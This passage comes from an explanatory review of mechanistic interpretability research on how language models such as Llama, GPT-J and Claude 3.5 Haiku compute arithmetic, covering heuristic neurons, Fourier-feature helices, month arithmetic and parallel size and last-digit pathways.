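These results aren't directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, who used two-digit sums and counted a single answer. They also concern written steps, while the Gemma-2 results concern answers given immediately.

### Tracing arithmetic to training documents

Counting how often numbers appear in a corpus shows only that accuracy and frequency are correlated. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead estimated which documents had contributed to particular answers. They used influence functions, a statistical method that approximates how the probability of an output would change if a given document had more or less weight in training. An exact measurement would require retraining the model without each document in turn, which would take far too much computation.

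They studied two of Cohere's models, Command R 7B and 35B, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer. Each model answered 40 factual questions and worked through 40 mathematical ones in written steps. Only the 7B model was given plain arithmetic problems, which took two steps, such as (7 − 4) × 7. The other mathematical tasks were finding the slope of a line and solving linear equations.

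For the 7B model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the 35B model the figures were 30% and zero. The researchers did find the results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, but in documents that had not ranked near the top.

Ruis and colleagues found that documents that influenced a model's answer to one math question also tended to influence its answers to others of the same type, even though the numbers differed. This pattern held in three of the four combinations of model and task they examined, and mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. They conclude that the models draw on documents that demonstrate a procedure rather than retrieving the answers.

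This conclusion is somewhat uncertain for arithmetic, because a fact like 7 − 4 = 3 presumably occurs in so many documents that the model could have memorized it without any single document having much influence. The same objection applies to some of the factual questions, though, such as the height of Mount Everest. The analysis also covered only a sample of the training text (5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens) and ignored later fine-tuning. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents outside the sample, but consider this unlikely for such simple sums.

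The finding is also limited because the answers include written steps. A model that writes out 7 − 4 = 3 and then 3 × 7 = 21 needs a procedure to choose and order the steps, but it could still recall each result from memory. The influence scores cover the whole written answer, so they can't rule out that the model follows a procedure but recalls the individual results.

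## Arithmetic by many partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a model might work out a result such as 7 − 4 = 3 within a forward pass. They think models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raise the logits of answers that fit it. The right answer ends up with the highest logit because these small increases add up to more for it than for any other answer.

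### Where the network produces the answer

This account builds on *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023), which studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" after two solved examples, then patched in activity from questions with other operands to see which components changed the answer. The largest effects came from the first MLP layer at the operands, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last position, and the MLP layers around layer 20 at that position.

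Changing the operands usually changes the result too, so this experiment can't separate the components that hold the operands from those that hold the result. Stolfo and colleagues therefore also patched between questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the later MLP layers at the last position accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLP layers when the results differed, but 4.4% when they were the same. The attention layers with the largest effect were the same in both cases. Attention therefore seems to carry the operands to the last position, where MLP layers turn them into an answer. They found the same pattern in three other models, including one with extra training on arithmetic.

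The pattern may also be a sign that a model is good at arithmetic, though the evidence comes from only two models, too few to establish a rule. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) applied the logit lens to GPT-NeoX-20B, which does simple sums well, and GPT-2 XL, which doesn't. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the operands often became the top prediction after an attention layer but never after an MLP layer, and the right answer emerged late. GPT-2 XL showed no such division between attention and MLP layers.

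Nikankin and colleagues identified the attention heads that Llama3-8B uses for arithmetic. One copies the first operand to the equals sign, one copies the operator and one copies the second operand. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20.

### How support for 158 adds up

Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons of Llama3-8B one at a time and found that few of them mattered much. When they replaced all but about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the second half of the network with averages, faithfulness stayed high. The whole circuit, with every MLP neuron included, had a faithfulness of 0.96. Any two of the four operations shared slightly over half of their important neurons.

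On the prompt "226 − 68 =", neurons in the first MLP layer respond to properties of each number. One responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. At the equals sign, the layer-24 neuron for results between 150 and 180 then activates and makes the model more likely to output a number in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties of the problem, such as 226 being even.

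A simplified calculation shows how such support could single out one number. Suppose all numbers from 0 to 999 start with equal logits and only three rules apply: the result is between 150 and 180, it ends in 8, and its tens digit is 5. Only 158 fits all three, but 20 other numbers fit two of them, including 168 and 258. If each rule adds 2 to the logits of the numbers that fit it, 158 is the most likely answer but has a probability of only 11%. If each rule adds 6, the probability is 95%. The real model has many more neurons, so each can contribute less.

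Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a direct heuristic if it responds to a combination of both operands and raises the logits of the matching results, as the 150–180 neuron does. An indirect heuristic responds to only one operand, so it can't single out the right result. For example, a first number below 100 leaves many sums possible. One such neuron in layer 16 raises the logits of 922, 169 and 322, which have no obvious connection to the pattern it responds to. The researchers think neurons like this often supply information to later layers.

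### Sorting the neurons

To find out how common such neurons are, the team looked at plots of neuron activity and identified five kinds of pattern: ranges, remainders, digit patterns (such as a 5 in the tens place), equal operands and, for division only, small sets of unrelated results. A program then compared every important neuron with every rule.

With operands from 0 to 300, 4,216 subtractions satisfy the rule that the result is between 150 and 180. To test a neuron against this rule, the program lists the 4,216 subtractions on which the neuron is most active. If more than 60% of them satisfy the rule, the neuron is classified as implementing it. For direct heuristics, the program first multiplies the neuron's activity by the logit that its output vector gives to the right answer, so the neuron's output must also favour answers that fit the rule. A neuron can match several rules.

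By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. This is less impressive than it sounds because the 0.6 threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. An unrelated neuron would reach an overlap of about 0.09 with the 150–180 rule by chance, but 0.5 with the rule that the first operand is even, since that is true of half of all subtractions. The program also tries many rules, including 83 different remainders for each operand and for the result, which gives each neuron more chances to match one by accident. The researchers had no independent labels, so they chose the threshold by estimating the rates of false matches and missed matches by hand.

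### Removing neurons

To test whether the model needs these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero. They then gave the model 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that didn't, all of which it had answered correctly before. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems that fit, and by less on the others. Zeroing neurons can lower accuracy just by removing a constant signal, as Yavuz found with questions about capitals, but that should affect both groups of problems.

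Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Some neurons also stay inactive on problems that fit their rule, so removing them doesn't change the model's answers to those problems.

In a second experiment, the researchers worked out which rules each problem's operands and answer satisfied, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. This is better evidence than the first experiment because the numbers in a problem were enough to predict which neurons the model relied on to solve it.

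The team got similar results in Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, with a weaker effect in the last two. Pythia-6.9B got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and GPT-J got only 23% and 9%. The experiments used only problems that the model had answered correctly, so the results explain how these two models behave on a minority of addition and subtraction problems.

### Why some answers are wrong

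Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right in this range of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. More neurons matched the problems it got wrong, but together those neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer. If the model had lacked the rules for those problems, fewer neurons should have matched them, so the mistakes came from rules that failed to activate or gave the right answer too little support.

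The difference in support was small, and the analysis covered only support for the right answer. A model gets a problem wrong when another number has a higher logit, so strong support for a wrong answer could matter just as much as weak support for the right one.

### Development during training

The heuristics might have replaced an earlier method, such as a table of memorized sums. Nikankin and colleagues could look for one because Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training. They examined copies from step 23,000, the earliest they found good enough at arithmetic, to step 143,000, the last.

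The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. At each stage, the neurons that kept their role to the end accounted for an average of 79% of all heuristic neurons' contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that heuristics were the main method throughout, although the evidence doesn't rule out a different method before step 23,000. The model also never became good at addition, so a stronger model could have developed differently.

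### A bag of rules or a procedure in pieces?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models rely on neither a robust algorithm nor memorized sums. The case against memorized sums is fairly strong. There are 90,601 additions with operands from 0 to 300, and a few thousand neurons are enough to compute most of them. Many of these neurons respond to regular patterns that cover thousands of problems. A model could store memorized sums across shared neurons, but there would be no reason to expect such patterns if it did.

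The case against Llama3-8B using an algorithm is weaker. Its mistakes on three-digit numbers show that it lacks a perfect one, but it could be carrying out a systematic procedure imprecisely. The ablations are also inconclusive, because a procedure that worked out the last digit and the approximate size would need neurons for those properties too, and removing them would also hurt the matching problems most.

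The explanation is also incomplete, because knowing which patterns the neurons respond to doesn't explain how the network computes those patterns. To respond to results between 150 and 180, for example, a neuron must receive input that already reflects the difference between 226 and 68. It could detect this range by adding a signal that grows with the first number to one that shrinks with the second. It is harder to see how a neuron detects that the result ends in 8.

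*Modular Arithmetic* argues for a more orderly process. Its experiments looked for groups of neurons that each handle one digit column in sums of three-digit numbers without carries. On 347 + 231, Llama 3 8B normally answers 578. When the researchers replaced the activity of the units-column neurons with their activity on 261 + 512 = 773, the answer became 573. Such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

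These success rates are good evidence that the columns are partly separate, but the swap still failed in many cases. The groups were also large. In Llama 3 8B, they contained about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer they covered, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

*Modular Arithmetic* suggests that the two accounts are compatible, because heuristic neurons may be parts of the column groups. In a small check, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. This explanation can't cover every heuristic neuron, because Nikankin and colleagues found one that responds to differences divisible by 8, such as 192 and 384, and divisibility by 8 depends on all three digits.

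Some of the periodic patterns may belong to a more exact computation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that form clusters, each computing the sum for a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Someone examining these neurons one at a time could easily mistake them for separate rules about remainders. The next section explains how the computation works.

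Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in that they defined the categories themselves. They couldn't identify a pattern in the 9% of neurons that matched no rule, and those neurons may implement something people have no name for.

The results may also not apply to models that write one digit at a time, such as Gemma 2 9B. On three-digit sums in that model, *Modular Arithmetic* found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, which the model writes first. It also found a group for the tens digit that shrank after a few layers, but no group for the units digit.

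A model that uses separate rules and one that works column by column would differ most on longer sums. Neither study included answers above 1,000, so their experiments can't show which account predicts success on those sums.

### The same sum in digits, words and code

Benchmarks often put arithmetic inside a story or a program. Stolfo and colleagues found an early hint that a model uses some of the same neurons for arithmetic when the format changes. They ranked the neurons in one layer of GPT-J by their effect on the output and compared the top 400 for different tasks. Sums in digits and sums in number words shared 50% of these neurons. They shared 22–23% with a task that only required repeating a number from the prompt, and no more than chance with factual questions.

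Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, using three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same calculations as bare sums, Python code and word problems, and the models answered each one immediately with a single token. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect, then kept those that ranked high in all three formats.

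In Llama-3-8B, the shared neurons were nearly sufficient for addition and subtraction when the researchers replaced the other neurons in the later layers with averages. Removing the shared neurons severely impaired the model's arithmetic, while removing random ones had little effect. The researchers left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the result covers only the last part of the computation, not how the model reads a story or a program.

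The models multiplied much more accurately in some formats than in others. Out of 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B got 75.4% right when they were written as bare arithmetic, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 21.0%, 73.3% and 48.2%. A benchmark that used only one of these formats would give a poor idea of how well the model multiplies in the others.

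Naganna and colleagues took calculations that Llama-3-8B got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. When the failed format was a bare calculation, this corrected over 97% of the wrong additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the wrong multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers infer that the failures come from the activity of the shared neurons, not from a separate circuit.

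The first half of that inference is better supported than the second. In a successful run, these neurons help write the right answer, so their activity may simply have carried the answer with it. The experiment shows that the last layers could still use the right activity when they received it, but not what went wrong earlier. A different circuit in the earlier layers could be responsible.

Only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched the same set of rule types in all three formats, though the share was highest for addition, at 53.9%. This criterion is strict because one neuron can match several types, and a single difference counts as a mismatch. The average overlap between two formats was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

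### Arithmetic and grammar

The overlap in neurons between formats would be weak evidence about arithmetic if those neurons served every kind of task. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. They defined each task's circuit as the 2.5% of connections between components with the largest estimated effect, and tested how well one task's circuit performed another task.

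In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for calculations such as 2 × 1 + 3 had a faithfulness of 0.60 on its own task and 0.53 on the same calculations written in number words. Its faithfulness on making a verb agree with its subject was −0.01, so it didn't help with that task. Circuits for language tasks partly worked on the calculations. The verb circuit scored 0.24, and in Llama-3.1-8B a circuit for naming categories (a rose is a flower) scored 0.34, compared with 0.58 for the arithmetic circuit. Kisako and colleagues warn that a few influential connections may serve several tasks, so two circuits with little overlap are not necessarily independent.

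Kisako and colleagues also tested whether models could name the part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 × 5 in 6 + 2 × 5. Qwen3-8B did this perfectly, but the circuit it used scored only 0.24 on calculation. The researchers suggest that models may not work through an expression in the order people do, and may rely on memory or heuristics. This is a guess, because their experiment didn't look for heuristic neurons. Even so, a model that can state the order of operations may not follow it when it calculates.

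### Comparing quantities with units

Heuristics can also explain errors in a task that seems to require an exact conversion. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models had to answer immediately. The researchers measured how close each pair was by

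margin = log(r₁) − log(r₂) + log(s₁) − log(s₂)

where r is the number and s is the size of its unit in metres. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, so the second length is slightly larger. The models did well when the margin was far from zero and much worse when it was close. In close pairs with different units, the larger number comes with the smaller unit, so the two clues point to opposite answers.

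The team then tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one answer. On pairs where one length was at most about 1.6 times the other, the margin between the lengths explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences. Knowing which number is larger and which unit is larger explained 76%. Part of that advantage comes from reducing each comparison to a yes or no, because the exact sizes of the same two differences explained just 6%.

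Sasaki and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to swap the parts of the model's activity that correspond to the difference in numbers and the difference in units. These swaps changed the answer as predicted more often than swaps of the parts that correspond to the two lengths on a common scale. The experiment identified directions in the activity rather than individual neurons, so it supports a looser version of the heuristics account than the one for arithmetic.

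A benchmark score would depend heavily on the choice of pairs. If most questions were like whether 3 km is longer than 40 cm, these models would score high on unit conversion, and only close pairs would reveal how often they convert units incorrectly.

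## Arithmetic by rotation: numbers represented as circles

Neurons that seem to apply separate rules about remainders may belong to a more regular scheme. In this scheme, a network stores each number as positions on several circles and adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. Researchers first found this scheme in small networks trained only on arithmetic, then found much of it in pretrained language models.

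### Storing and adding numbers on circles

A circle of period T is like a clock face with T hours. Counting up by 1 turns the hand by 360°/T, and after T steps it is back where it started, so its position gives the remainder on division by T. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 17, which is at position 1 on a circle of period 2, position 2 on period 5, position 7 on period 10 and position 17 on period 100. A network can store the position of a number n as the two coordinates of a point:

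x = cos(360° × n / T), y = sin(360° × n / T)

Such a pair is a Fourier feature, named after the mathematical technique of breaking a pattern into waves of different periods. Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle separately. For 6 + 8, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum of angles | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
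| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14 |

The network has coordinates rather than angles, but two standard identities give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The first three circles show that the answer is even and ends in 4, but this is true of 4, 14 and 24. A circle of period 20 would separate 14 from the other two, but 4 and 24 would still share a position. The circle of period 100 separates all three, placing them at 14.4°, 50.4° and 86.4°.

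The circle of period 100 could in principle identify every number below 100 alone, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would turn 14 into 13 or 15. On the circle of period 2, 13 and 15 are on the opposite side from 14.

To choose an answer, the network can give each candidate c a score that is highest when c matches the sum on every circle:

score(c) = sum over periods T of cos(360° × (a + b − c) / T)

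With the four periods above and equal weights, 14 scores 4.00, its neighbours 13 and 15 score 1.12, and 4 and 24 score 3.81. A network that adds this way should therefore rarely be off by 1, and its errors should often be exactly 10.

### From small networks to pretrained models

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how small transformers solve modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. The networks turned addition into rotation around a circle. They first memorized training examples, then gradually built the rotation mechanism, and finally lost the memorized answers. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) describes how the network maps the inputs a and b to sines and cosines, combines them with trigonometric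 identities, and scores each candidate answer c with the cosine of (a + b − c) at several frequencies.

Circles suit modular addition because its answers wrap around at p. Ordinary sums don't wrap around, so it was less obvious that language models would use circles for them. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for circles in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly in a single token.

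They then split each layer's contribution to the logits into waves. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and much longer waves favoured numbers of roughly the right size. To test whether the model needed both, the researchers filtered out periods above or below about 10. This left the following accuracy, in percent:

| Filtered layers | Long periods removed | Short periods removed |
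|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLP | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

The errors also fit this account. Without long periods in the MLP layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually kept the right last digit. Without short periods in the attention layers, answers were off by less than 6.

Pretraining on ordinary text seems to produce these features. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it developed no short-period waves, reached only 94.4% accuracy and was often off by 1. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached 54% accuracy. It reached 100% in all five runs when they copied its number vectors from the pretrained model and held them fixed.

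The team found the same short periods in GPT-J and Phi-2, which were not fine-tuned on addition but were shown four solved examples. Most of these models' wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, as were all the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The errors alone are weak evidence that the models represent numbers as circles, since a model that added column by column and dropped a carry would also be off by 10.

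*Convergent Evolution* shows that number vectors can have a periodic pattern, with a clear peak at some period T, even when a simple classifier cannot recover the remainder on division by T. Transformers and linear recurrent networks learned the same peaks, but classifiers did not recover the remainders equally well from both.

### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a fuller account for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models added two numbers from 0 to 99 and gave the answer at once as a single token, with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. The proposal is that a model stores a number a as

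h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The angles here are in radians, and C is a matrix that places the nine values in the residual stream. One circle combined with the steadily growing term a would trace a helix, like a coiled spring, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalized helix.

To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and patched in the activity for the original number. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The nine directions along which the activity varied most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't just flexible enough to fit anything.

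The helix account does not explain the remaining 14% of the patching effect. The helix also did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the model may store numbers in other ways too.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the proposed method of addition the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. This differs from the finding that attention layers perform most of the short-period computation in fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, so the roles of attention and MLP layers may depend on the model or its training.

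The evidence that GPT-J builds a helix for the sum is stronger than the evidence for how it does so. The researchers approximated the input to each important neuron as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b. This preserved about 75% of the performance they got with the real inputs. But they could not find the step that combines the angles, and they only suspect it uses the trigonometric identities. Other researchers had already found small networks that use circles in a different way, known as the Pizza algorithm. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect on the answer than in GPT-J, which suggests this model uses a modified method.

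GPT-J's mistakes support the rotation account. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was too low by exactly 10 in 46% of cases and too high by exactly 10 in 28%. These errors more likely come from the last step, where numbers 10 away from the right answer also get high logits, than from dropped carries. Dropped carries would make low answers more common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, but low answers were no more common in those sums.

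### Six months after August

Months and weekdays repeat, so a model could answer questions about them by moving around a circle with 12 or 7 positions. Earlier work found that language models arrange months and weekdays in circles. Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B calculates with those circles by having it immediately answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that it instead computes 8 + 6 = 14, then converts 14 to February.

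The model's accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one full cycle ahead | 82 | 92 | 97 |
| Up to two full cycles ahead | 65 | 71 | 71 |

The model was right every time when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was more than 12. This was the first sign that the model doesn't rotate around a circle of months, because on such a circle, four months after November is no harder to find than four months after January.

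The researchers used distributed alignment search on each task separately to find where the model combines the two inputs. At the last position, just before the layer 18 MLP, swapping either the starting point or the offset between prompts changed the answer as predicted in 93–99% of cases. After that MLP, the inputs were much harder to swap separately, but swapping the result worked in 85–98% of cases. The researchers could not find a circle of months, weekdays or hours at that position until layers 22 to 25, too late to be used in the calculation.

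Swapping activity between tasks gave more direct evidence. For example, placing activity from "6 + 8 =" in any question about months should make the model answer February. Such swaps gave the predicted result at least 40% of the time in all three tasks. For months, they did so about as often as the model answered correctly without intervention.

In the other direction, the researchers placed activity from "six months after August" in an addition prompt, and the model output 14. This worked for over 60% of the month questions, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit for months because it never needs it. The model never output a month in this experiment. It also gave different numbers for questions with the same answer, such as 3 and 15 for March, so at this stage the activity represents the sum rather than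 the month.

The swaps also showed that Llama sometimes computed the correct sum even when its final answer was wrong. It got "twenty months after October" wrong, but swapping its activity from that question into an addition prompt produced the correct sum, 30. Across the month questions it got wrong, 63% of the swaps recovered the right sum. In those cases the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. A benchmark that scores only the month would not distinguish this failure from a wrong sum.

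Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the question. For offsets of up to 12 months, accuracy was 81% with the standard question, 51% when the question was about a birthday, and 19% when it was about a pregnant woman's due date.

### The addition neurons

The 28 neurons mentioned in the previous section are in layer 18 and make up about 0.2% of its neurons. Feucht and colleagues selected them because their output vectors lay mostly in the directions representing the result of an addition. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on addition and from 81% to 37% on months up to one cycle ahead. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero instead left accuracy at 86% and 78%, respectively. The rest of the network was intact, so these 28 neurons are nearly sufficient for this layer's part of the work but not for addition as a whole.

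The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. In one neuron of period 5, the first reading responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, such as 15:00, and the second to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, such as 6 and 11. The trigonometric identities also require such products, though the researchers don't show that the neurons compute them exactly. For "four hours after 18:00", the output vectors in each of the four groups with the shortest periods add up to an arrow pointing to 22 on that group's circle.

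Only two neurons have a period of 2. Without them, probability shifted from the right answer to its immediate neighbours, as expected if short periods help tell close numbers apart.

The team found further evidence by training probes on plain sums to read the position on each circle. On questions about months, these probes revealed circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers then used the probes' directions to change the sum represented in the model's activity, which on average moved the answer to the intended month. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the method largely failed on some questions, including "three months after January". This suggests that other activity also influences the answer. Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete".

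Weekdays fit the pattern less neatly. The researchers had to number Monday as 5 to predict the results of swaps between weekdays and sums, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

The study covers one model and only questions that require counting forwards, not backwards, as in "Which month is four months before July?" It also doesn't establish how Llama converts 14 to February. The model performed worse when asked directly for a remainder, as in "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", even with sums in the same range. A modular arithmetic test in that form would therefore underestimate how well the model does the same calculation in questions about dates.

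### Testing the shapes and training them

Kumar and colleagues, whose strict criteria for arithmetic representations are described in an earlier section, later compared several possible shapes in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had studied. A simple helix with one period fitted best in only 2 of 1,457 cases, and a plain circle in 4. In nearly all the others, the best fit was either a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, or a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that combines two circles. A helix is a special case of a ribbon, so this result refines the earlier account rather than contradicting it.

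More importantly, they tested whether a shape belongs to the quantity researchers have linked it to. They removed the directions that represent related quantities and fitted the shape again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the shape did not get stronger, and they classify these shapes as inherited from the related quantities. None of the shapes for answer digits or carries passed this test, so a circle for the last digit may be a by-product of how the model represents the numbers that determine it. Removing inherited shapes still affected the output about as often as removing the others.

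When Llama did addition, removing a single shape lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points on average, far less than removing the 28 neurons did. The experiments are hard to compare because Kumar and colleagues removed the shape for one quantity at a time and did not test layer 18.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether making the circles more precise would improve the answers. They trained a small set of added weights in Llama 3.1 8B to move the layer 18 activity for each starting month and offset closer to its ideal positions on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20. The training never used the correct answers. On month questions with sums up to 96, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% from ordinary training on correct answers.

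A follow-up test weakens this evidence for the circles. When the team copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy was 37.3%, hardly better than before. They recovered most of the gain by instead copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most. Training on the circles must therefore have changed other activity that mattered more for the answers. The improved circles may have helped so little because many of the original errors came from converting a correct sum to a month, which more precise inputs to the addition would not fix.

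## Rough size and last digit computed in parallel

In March 2025, soon after Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed their helix, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described addition differently. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" without written steps. In their account, one part of the network estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit, and 95 is the number that fits both.

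### Operand plots and lookup features

The researchers made an attribution graph for this prompt. To find out what each feature in it responds to, they ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign. An operand plot shows this activity on a square, with a along one side and b along the other. A stripe parallel to a side means the feature responds to one of the numbers. A diagonal stripe means it responds to their sum, because 36 + 59, 37 + 58 and 38 + 57 lie on the same diagonal. A regular grid of dots means it responds to the last digits. Nikankin and colleagues had already plotted neurons this way.

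The plots showed three kinds of feature. "Add" features respond to one of the two numbers, lookup-table features respond to a combination of both, and "sum" features respond to a property of the result. For 36 + 59, they form two main pathways:

- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup feature for 6 + 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
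- **Rough size:** features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a lookup feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums near 92.

The labels are approximate, and the rough-size pathway has two branches, one more precise than the other. The pathways meet in features for sums ending in 95. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

The lookup step is necessary because of how these features work. A feature is active when its total input is high enough, and that input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second:

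f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b)

It follows that f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4), because both sides contain the same four amounts. If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Lookup features avoid this problem because each one detects a single combination, and a sum feature can then respond to several lookup features. The neurons in Llama 3.1 8B multiply two readings of their input, so this constraint doesn't apply to them.

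### How accurate the estimate must be

Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The last digit therefore settles the answer if the estimate narrows the sum to a window of ten. As a simplified model, suppose the network chooses the number with last digit d that is closest to its estimate m:

answer = d + 10 × round((m − d) / 10)

With m = 92 and d = 5, the fraction is 8.7, which rounds to 9, so the answer is 95. The answer is correct as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 90 is equally close to 85 and 95, and an estimate of 89 gives 85. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten would not be accurate enough, because 40 + 60 = 100 is halfway between 95 and 105.

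Knowing the last digit makes a rough estimate much more useful. If the estimate's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, rounding it to the nearest whole number gives the right sum only 20% of the time. Choosing the nearest number with the correct last digit raises this to 99%. With a standard deviation of 5, the figures are 8% and 68%, and nearly all the remaining mistakes are off by exactly 10.

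Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well GPT-J could add using size alone. They fitted a straight line to its representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, then added numbers by adding their positions along the line. The line fitted closely (R² = 0.997), but this method got less than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

The rough estimate must be off by less than 5 however large the numbers are, which is about 5% of a sum near 95 but only 0.5% of a sum near 950. To add longer numbers this way, a network would need a more precise estimate or exact information about more digits.

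### Suppressing one pathway at a time

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activity. Suppressing the last-digit features for either number also suppressed the lookup feature for 6 + 9 and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the rough-size pathway mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. The two pathways therefore seem largely separate.

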